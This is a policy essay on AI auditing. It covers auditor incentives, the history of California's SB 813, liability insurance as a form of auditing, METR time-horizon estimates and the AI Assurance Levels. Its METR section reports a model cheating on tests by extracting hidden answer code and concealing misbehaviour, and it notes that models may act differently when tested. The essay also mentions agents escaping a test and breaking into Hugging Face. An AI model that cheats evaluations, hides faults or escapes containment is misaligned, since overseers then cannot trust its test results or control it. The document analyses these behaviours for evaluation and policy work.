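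The model's hardest assumption to meet is that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If the government learns of only a fraction q of the misses, a useless auditor keeps its payment g the rest of the time and earns g × (1 − q) on average. Doing the job well is then more profitable only if g is greater than 1 ÷ q. With the paper's payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 per cent of all misses. If it discovered one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10, or ten times the extra cost of doing the job well. Even one in ten might be optimistic for the rare disasters that matter most in frontier AI.

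A fine on top of the lost payment would make up for some of the misses that nobody discovers. The researchers also tried this and found that a large enough fine for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster drives out poor auditing, except where the risks are low. But good auditors also miss things, and if they can't show they did everything they reasonably could, they may decide the business isn't worth the risk.

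## California's SB 813: from liability shield to voluntary verification

In a regulatory market, the law requires developers to hire a licensed auditor. California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire similar auditors. It originally encouraged them to do so by protecting those that passed an audit from most claims for injury or damage. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 keeps the auditors but drops the protection. Weil's July 2026 statement that the bill had failed is therefore correct only about the liability shield.

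### Certification as a defence

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their patients' records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for private certification of AI.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued for a similar bargain in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom, the group behind the 2026 workshop on IVOs, sponsored the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to certify developers.

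Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. The bill called them multistakeholder regulatory organizations, and later versions call them IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing AI systems and for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping human control. The attorney general would judge the applicant's plan, staff and independence from the AI industry.

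If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence. The defendant would win even if it had been careless, unless it had caused the harm on purpose. The defence went further than Ball's proposal because it was not limited to misuse by customers. It covered companies that used a certified system as well as the developer that built it.

### What a shield does to the choice of audit

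A liability shield gives certifiers an excludable benefit to sell, because only certified developers can use the defence in court. The defence is worth as much to a developer as the damages it would otherwise expect to pay, so a developer that courts are likely to hold liable would pay a lot for it.

The developer gets the same defence from a quick audit as from a deep one, provided both lead to a certificate. In the first section's example, customers pay $5m for either certificate, although the quick audit costs $1m and prevents no harm to outsiders, while the deep one costs $10m and prevents $100m of harm. If courts made the developer pay a fifth of the harm it causes, it would owe $20m for skipping the deep audit.

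| What the certificate does in court | No audit | Quick audit | Deep audit | Developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | –$20m | –$16m | –$5m | Deep |
| Defeats every claim | –$20m | $4m | –$5m | Quick |

Without the shield, the developer buys the deep audit to avoid paying damages. With the shield, it gains $24m by getting a quick audit instead of none, so demand for audits is very strong, but outsiders bear the $100m of expected harm without compensation. Weil objects that shields reward a developer only for whatever earns the shield. A developer that discovers a danger its certifier never asked about has no legal reason to pay to fix it.

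The certifier could prevent this by refusing to certify anyone based on a quick audit. But the developer in the example would then buy the deep audit even without a shield. A shield restricted to deep audits makes a difference only when even a careful developer expects lawsuits over accidents that no audit could have prevented.

### The case against the shield

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of the bill argued similarly that negligence law gives a company reason to keep looking for dangers, whereas a certified developer could stop once it had met the certifier's requirements. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. Such a company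 might even prefer not to investigate, because the less it knew, the harder it would be to show that it had meant to cause harm.

A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down an airliner. In that scenario, the developer would keep its liability protection even if the attorney general had already begun revoking the certifier's designation.

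The committee also doubted that the certifiers would stay strict. They would compete for developers' business, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors competed for factories, and might lower their standards to win it. The attorney general had to designate at least one of them and could not change an applicant's plan. A certifier would show its independence by auditing its own board and funding and submitting the results. The bill didn't explain how the attorney general would monitor a certifier between applications.

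Trade associations also opposed the bill, even though it offered their members a liability shield. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning. TechNet, a technology industry group, wanted California to use established standards bodies. Both worried that certifiers would not draw on the industry's knowledge. Their opposition suggests that legal protection alone was not enough to win the industry's support, though individual developers might still have accepted the shield.

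### What supporters said

A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate, so independent experts should write the standards and answer to the government. Hadfield and Clark make much the same case for regulatory markets. This is a reason to use private auditors, but not a reason to protect anybody who passes an audit from lawsuits.

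The argument for the shield is that developers need a reason to volunteer for certification. The bill's findings claimed that a lower risk of litigation would encourage investment and that legal protection would encourage developers to take more care. Certifiers would also have had a reason to be careful, because the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That threat would have been weaker for rare disasters, because a lax certifier might operate for years before one happened.

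A liability shield attracts the most developers where liability was already doing the most to make them careful. Supporters could fairly say that the alternative in California was usually no audit at all. If courts rarely made developers pay for the harm they caused, the public would lose little by giving up liability in return for an audit. But the shield would then be worth little to developers too, and few would pay for a thorough audit to get it.

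The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that a developer could already get some legal credit for an audit. When courts decide whether a defendant was negligent, they consider whether it followed industry standards. A developer could therefore use its compliance with a certifier's standards as evidence of care, and the injured person could argue that those standards were poor.

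### A weaker benefit, then none

On 29 April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. People who sue for negligence generally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have helped developers little. It left courts free to examine what the developer had actually done. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May, and it went no further that year.

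The version McNerney brought back in January 2026 had no liability provisions. A new eight-member state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. Its members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds. The commission would also advise state agencies on what to require when they bought AI.

Under the January version of the bill, each IVO would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and targets, and the commission could accept or reject the plan but not change it. Hadfield and Clark would instead have elected governments decide what level of risk is acceptable.

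The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. In June McNerney rewrote it so that the commission itself would set a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes IVOs as "super-auditors" who would apply the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, thought the advanced standard would give developers that exceeded the minimum a credible way to show it. British companies that kept their audits after audits became optional for them seem to have gained in this way.

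Assembly staff estimated that the commission and its standards would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and the two tiers. Six days later the Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### The law as signed

The law, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, makes the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, responsible for designating IVOs. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says the law takes effect on 1 January and calls the framework voluntary. The law expressly states that developers have no duty to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

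The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, how it will choose among them, and when it will suspend or remove an IVO. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO and, unlike the 2025 bill, does not require the state to designate any. Developers may therefore have to wait until 2028 or later to hire one.

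To judge whether an applicant is independent, the agency must consider whether

- the company being assessed has any operational or management hold over it,
- it can reach its conclusions free from that company's control,
- it manages its conflicts of interest, so that money doesn't affect its judgment, and
- its fees are at reasonable market rates and do not depend on what it finds.

The last of these points replaced a stricter rule. The text of 24 August barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. Two days later, an amendment removed the word "financial" and explicitly allowed the company to pay the IVO. Read strictly, the earlier rule might have made it hard for any IVO to support itself on developers' fees, and the bill provided no other funding.

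As with credit ratings, a client can still hire somebody more lenient next time, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The final law lets developers choose their IVO and doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from a single developer. The agency could add such a limit to its criteria, and probably should, given how few frontier developers there are.

The law also does little to help outsiders tell a good audit from a bad one. An IVO must report each year on its standards and methods and on changes in its governance and funding. Earlier versions would also have made it report the combined results of its assessments, the remedies it had prescribed and whether developers had carried them out, but the final law does not. The law also doesn't require the agency to inspect an IVO's work, as American regulators have done with company auditors since the Enron scandal, though poor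 record-keeping can count against an IVO. An IVO has no right to see anything a developer wants to withhold.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the bill to the end, said the bill did not do enough to ensure that IVOs are competent and credible. That criticism is reasonable, although the agency's criteria could still address part of it. Anthropic supported the law as a simple first step and said more work was needed to ensure that independent experts evaluate developers' safeguards.

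### The companion registry

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have enrolled auditors with the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for AI audits that any other state statute might require.

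When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined SB 813 in July 2026, no such statutes existed. Legislators had written audit requirements into several AI bills and then removed them. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405, calling AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and saying it lacked standards for audits and for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to requiring audits.

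The two laws may matter more as preparation for a mandate than as a way to create a market for audits. Once the state has a list of auditors and published criteria for choosing them, opponents of a mandate will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the work.

### Why a developer might still buy

A small legal benefit remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts already do, this mostly confirms existing practice. The Business Software Alliance complained that the law does not define "identified standards", and feared that courts would come to expect voluntary audits.

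In the earlier example, an audit that persuaded courts to cut the developer's expected damages of $20m by a tenth would be worth $2m, which is enough to cover the cost of the quick audit but not the deep one. But a court can now ask how thorough the audit was and give a shallow one little weight, which it could not have done under the original shield. The deep audit would also still save the developer the full $20m by preventing the harm. Developers therefore have less reason to get an audit than they would have had under the 2025 bill, but more reason to make sure it is a good one.

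Other states have tried to keep more of the legal benefit for verified developers. Ohio's bill has a presumption of reasonable care like the one McNerney gave up. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer in court without protecting it fully. The pilot could show whether a partial benefit attracts developers and, if the state compares the audits, whether developers choose the more demanding IVOs.

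Fathom expected verified companies to gain an advantage over their competitors. Business customers may well prefer a model that a state-designated IVO has examined, especially if they worry about their own losses. But they will have no state standard of exceptional safety to look for, and the agency must state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system. Government purchasing could have been a stronger incentive, but the commission that would have advised on it is gone. An insurer could also ask for an audit before covering a developer, although SB 813 does not require developers to have insurance.

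None of these buyers has much reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. An IVO's most dependable customers may be developers that must be audited under another law. Illinois has passed such a law for large frontier developers, and a federal discussion draft would license IVOs and require those developers to hire one twice a year.

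## Liability insurers as auditors of AI developers

Under most plans for IVOs, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, who loses little by being wrong. In July 2026 Weil proposed instead that the law require developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a policyholder injures, and that the insurer do the auditing. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that overestimated it would charge too much and lose the customer.

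The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories had a similar stake in accurate tests. But property owners wanted fire insurance without being required to buy it, because they stood to lose their own buildings. Developers have much less reason to insure against harm to strangers, especially harm too large for them ever to pay for. Weil therefore thinks the insurance has to be compulsory.

### What the insurer would do

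Before selling a policy, the insurer would estimate how likely the developer was to cause harm and how much harm it could cause. Weil expects the insurer to rely on what it can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used to build a model, the results of evaluations and the ways people can use the model. The insurer could hire the same kinds of specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm to run the tests. The outside firm would then be working for a client that loses money if the report understates the risk.

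An insurer would charge more when it had little evidence about a developer's safety, so the developer could lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. By contrast, an independent verification organization (IVO) under California's SB 813 sees only what the developer chooses to show.

An insurer would have reason to keep monitoring the developer, because its money would stay at risk for as long as the policy ran. It could write safety rules into the contract, or refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a fault. Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can refuse to pay when a policyholder breaks the terms. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.) A compulsory scheme would need a rule for such refusals, because refusing to pay also hurts the developer's victims.

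Each policy would cover the developer as a whole for a year. Ordinary model updates would not affect it, but a major change would require the insurer to assess the risk again, which is called re-underwriting. Weil's examples of major changes are a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model that was previously available only through the developer's servers, and abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

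Insurers already ask for evaluation results, procedures for human oversight and model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model can do, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). The article warns that an insurer may later treat the answers as promises and use them to deny a claim. A developer that fears this will probably disclose as little as it can.

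### A $1bn precaution

A lawsuit is a weak threat to a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay for all the damage it could do. Suppose a developer is worth $50bn and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500bn of harm. A precaution costing $1bn a year would halve that chance, sparing society an average of $2.5bn a year, well above its cost. But the developer can lose only the $50bn it owns, so the precaution would save it an average of 0.5 per cent of $50bn, or $0.25bn, a year. Because that is less than the precaution costs, the developer does not buy it.

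Now suppose the law requires $300bn of insurance cover, and that premiums track the risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $3bn a year without the precaution and $1.5bn with it. The developer saves $1.5bn by spending $1bn, so it buys the precaution. No insurer prices the remaining $200bn of harm, and the developer could pay at most $50bn of it.

| Compulsory cover | Saving on the premium | Saving on the developer's own expected loss | Does it buy the precaution? |
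|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0.25bn | No |
| $20bn | $0.1bn | $0.25bn | No |
| $300bn | $1.5bn | $0.25bn | Yes |

The middle row is closer to what insurers can sell. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of cover, even by combining several policies. He puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so $300bn of cover for a single developer would tie up more than a quarter of it.

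On the example's figures, the precaution pays for itself once $200bn is at stake, so a developer that could lose that much of its own money would buy it without insurance. Trout points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, and doubts that a $20bn claim would leave any of them unable to pay. He expects compulsory cover to fix the judgment-proof problem mainly at smaller developers, whose wealth is mostly in ideas and in staff who can leave. Weil says the worst harms would far exceed what selling off an AI company could raise. This is compatible with Trout's view, because Weil is considering losses much larger than $20bn.

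Trout still wants large developers to insure against catastrophes. He thinks their founders tend to be overconfident and that the race for customers draws money away from safety. Developers also spend too little on safety research that would help their rivals as much as themselves, but an insurer that covered several developers would benefit when any of them used the research.

For liability insurance to make AI developers more careful, premiums must fall when a developer takes more care. If the premium stayed the same, a developer fully insured against an accident would gain nothing by preventing it, and insurance would make it less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually limit it by making the policyholder pay part of each claim, and Weil proposes the same for AI developers.

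### What developers can buy now

In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the Financial Times. The company was considering setting aside investors' money for claims instead. A year later the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but could not find it, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, one of the biggest insurers, offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models.

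The Journal's source for the shortage is the head of Testudo, a small AI insurer with an interest in making demand look high. But Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the specialists, Armilla offered up to $25m of cover and AIUC up to $50m. The risk most widely advertised as covered was hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, and their contracts may cover less. The cover offered also matches actual incidents poorly. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, although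 a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found no cases of it. Only three covered fraud using fake video or audio, the most common kind of recent incident.

Small policies can still lead to useful tests. According to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*, Armilla tests a model before covering it and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis. But an insurer has little reason to spend more on an audit than it expects to save in claims. If it has a 1 per cent chance of paying out $50m, its expected loss is $0.5m, so it would not spend $10m on the deep audit in the first section's example, or even $1m on the quick one.

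### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its co-founder Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that an agent that passes the audit could get better insurance terms, much as a car with airbags does. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, describes 51 requirements, a yearly audit and further technical tests at least every quarter.

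AIUC issues the certificates, while other firms carry out the audits. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors. Schellman says it was the first, and that more than 60 corporate security leaders helped develop the standard. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, a Schellman client that makes AI agents for accountants, received its certificate in May 2026.

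Most of these descriptions come from companies that sell the standard or related services. Nobody has published claims data showing whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

AIUC-1 is a voluntary version of Weil's idea, since a company that certifies a bad AI agent may then have to insure it. But Leung and colleagues describe AIUC as a managing general agent, which prices and sells policies while other insurers supply the capital. AIUC's losses on a bad certificate therefore depend on its contract with those insurers. AIUC also benefits commercially when more companies seek certificates, and the auditors are paid by the companies they examine, as credit rating agencies are.

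The standard's main customers are businesses worried about agents they use or sell. A certificate for such an agent does not cover how well the developer of the underlying model protects that model from theft, or what the developer does with more dangerous models before release.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Most ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. The Wall Street Journal report credits the broker Aon with an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* attributes a similar figure to AIUC, so the figure's origin is unclear.

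New policy wording lets insurers exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The insurer Berkley has a still broader exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

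It is much less certain how many customers have lost cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filings of generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but the article calls the rollout limited. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

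Cyber insurers, by contrast, have often promised to pay when AI is involved, though the amount they cover may be small. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a customer with $5m of cyber cover might have only $500,000 available for an AI claim.

An insurer that excludes AI losses has no financial reason to examine AI systems, and one with silent cover may not know that it should. Exclusions could still lead to more testing if they push businesses towards specialist policies. For now, though, only insurers in a small part of the market have the motive that the fire insurers had.

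### Pricing without a history of accidents

Armilla and AIUC have sold this kind of cover for less than two policy years, so they have few claims to learn from. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and that the nuclear insurance pools priced cover for reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can set it high when they are unsure.

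Those examples show that insurers will price new risks. But to give the developer a reason to take the $1bn precaution, the premium must also fall by the right amount when the developer takes more care. It would take centuries of accident data to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent chance, so the insurer would have to rely on evaluations and expert judgement, like any other auditor.

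A liability insurer would have more at stake than other auditors, but its losses may come too late to discourage it from underpricing risk. If the chance of a claim is 1 per cent a year, an insurer that charges half the proper premium has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and in that time it can take customers from more careful rivals. Trout acknowledges that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business. He would prefer one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, which would have no competitor to undercut it. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, but the developers would also own their auditor.

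### When is the developer liable?

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, so it needs to know when a court would hold the developer liable. The attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, shows how uncertain this is. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, the cyber policy of a company attacked in this way may well pay. The developer's own position is less clear, because its policy for professional errors would generally require a wrongful act by the company, and someone would have to show what the company did or failed to do.

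If courts would hold the developer in the worked example liable only half the time, its total saving from the precaution with $300bn of cover would fall from $1.75bn to just under $0.9bn, and it would stop buying the precaution.

Trout has argued for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for a narrow set of catastrophes that injure third parties. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Insurers cannot introduce strict liability themselves, as Hadfield and Freedman also argue.

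### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. An error in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses, and their insurers would all receive claims at once. AI Central quotes an Aon executive who says insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from one company but cannot price this kind of failure. None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined covers the accumulated loss. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses could build up across different lines of insurance.

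Making the developer buy the cover would put more of the risk with one insurer, which could see how widely customers used the model. But that insurer could spread its losses over very few developers. Suppose it covers five developers like the one in the example, for $300bn each. It collects $15bn a year and expects a $300bn claim about once in 20 years. The premiums would cover the claims on average, but the accident could happen in the first year, so the insurer needs the $300bn from the start.

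If damages are large enough, the insurer also becomes judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay them in full. Weil concedes that it then has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and that the premium will not reflect the most extreme risks. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much.

### Nuclear pools and the terrorism backstop

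The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Private insurers formed pools to share the risk from reactors. Under the system that developed, the operators of all licensed reactors must help pay any accident costs above the private cover. Weil suggests the same arrangement for frontier developers and calls it shared residual liability.

Five developers worth $50bn each could pool $250bn to pay any judgment. If one of them bought the $1bn precaution, the group's expected bill would fall by $1.25bn a year, which is more than the precaution costs. But the developer that bought it would still save only $0.25bn, and its rivals would save the rest. The pool makes more money available to victims and gives the rivals a reason to want each other to take precautions, but they also need a way to bring that about. They could charge riskier members more, or appoint a joint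 inspector who would see what each developer hides from the others.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the federal government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorist attacks. The Act caps total payouts at $100bn a year. Some in the AI industry have asked for a federal backstop too, and Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap.

A backstop can compensate victims without making developers more careful. Suppose private insurers covered the first $20bn in the example and the government paid the next $280bn without charge. The precaution would save the developer only $0.1bn on its premium, so the developer would not buy it. To restore the full $1.5bn saving, the government would have to charge its own premium and lower it for safer developers. Trout has proposed a similar scheme for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Officials would then have to judge how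 safe each developer was, a job Weil wants to leave to insurers.

### Which parts need the state

Businesses can buy cover for their own AI losses without government help, and insurers can ask for tests in return. Compulsory cover for harm to strangers needs a law. That law would also have to restrict captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that used one would be judging its own risk with its own money. Trout would bar pure captives.

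Weil says the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules. That seems too optimistic, because to set the minimum, officials would need some idea of how much harm a developer could do. In the example, a minimum of $300bn changes the developer's decision but one of $20bn does not.

The risks that premiums leave out would require more expertise, and Weil wants targeted public oversight of them. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and answer in court for false ones. After a near miss, he would let courts award punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the developer almost caused.

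He expects ordinary insurance to help with extreme risks too, because tighter security and better containment prevent both small and large accidents. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since it began with a containment failure that could have led to something much worse. The argument is weaker for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no smaller claims beforehand that would lead an insurer to require better safeguards.

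## What an auditor can measure: METR's tests and the AI Assurance Levels

Insurers that want to price a developer's risk need something to measure, as do other auditors. One of the best-known measurements of AI comes from METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests how much models can do without supervision. In June it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimates differ only in how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR considered none of them robust.

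### The time horizon

The three figures are estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Write t for the time a person needs, h for the time horizon, and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is

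chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

which equals one half when t = h.

METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but this time it also tried excluding them and, separately, counting them as successes.

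| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | Range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The model's rank among its rivals is also uncertain, because the estimates include both 11.3 hours and 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks). At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

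A hypothetical model shows how much the result depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. On sixteen-hour tasks, the longest in the test, it completes 40 per cent without cheating, cheats on 30 per cent and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the curve crosses 50 per cent at about 8.5 hours. If we exclude the attempts where it cheated, the model completes 57 per cent of the remaining long tasks, and the curve crosses at about 33 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model completes 70 per cent of the long tasks, and the flatter curve crosses at about 1,250 hours. The last two estimates are longer than any task in the test, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range.

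### A certificate with a threshold

Suppose an insurer or a state certified only models with a time horizon under 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard scoring method and fail under the other two. If the rule required the whole range to be under 30 hours, the model would fail under the standard method too. Before anyone runs the test, the rule's writer has to decide how to score cheating and whether an uncertain result counts as a pass, because afterwards the developer will argue for whichever choices let the model pass.

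The standard scoring also makes it easier for a model that cheats to stay under an upper limit on time horizon. Cheating counts as failure, so the more a model cheats, the shorter its measured time horizon and the less capable it looks. This scoring is a cautious way to estimate how useful a model is, but it can understate how dangerous the model could be.

A threshold would have worked better for earlier models. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is far below 30 hours.

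METR has struggled since then to keep its tests hard enough for new models. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". METR also has limited capacity and may not test some models at all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

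METR still judged, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It also judged the model to be below Critical, the top threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is also below High, the next threshold down.

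METR's conclusion is an expert opinion based partly on the developer's own figures. A certificate could honestly report such an opinion, as company audit reports have since the 1930s, but presenting it as a measurement would be misleading.

### Checking the past and predicting the future

Auditors can more reliably verify what a developer has already done. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test by reading the logs and repeating part of the test, and can check whether a security control is in place by trying to get past it. A second auditor with the same access could confirm either finding, much as the second team in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes audits that verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. These audits work best for factual claims, such as which of a company's AI systems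 its monitors cover.

Nobody can yet verify that a model will behave safely in new conditions. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. With ten million uses a day, it could still fail about 10,000 times a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble how people will use the model, including in ways nobody has thought of yet. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

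A clean record is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these faults were easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR thinks nobody can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

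### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for what such access should include. It defines an audit much as the first section does, but requires the auditor's access to non-public information to be deep and secure.

They particularly want to avoid audits that draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what the auditor examined. A developer might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after an auditor has thoroughly tested the product. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of a larger system that chains many actions together.

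The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how many such errors the auditor can rule out. An API, in the first row, lets outside software send requests to a model.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents; key staff | That practice matches the documents and the company hides nothing | $300,000–$600,000 |
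| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff from several departments | That unexamined areas are similar and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1m or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models; training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has compromised it | Several million dollars a year |
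| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

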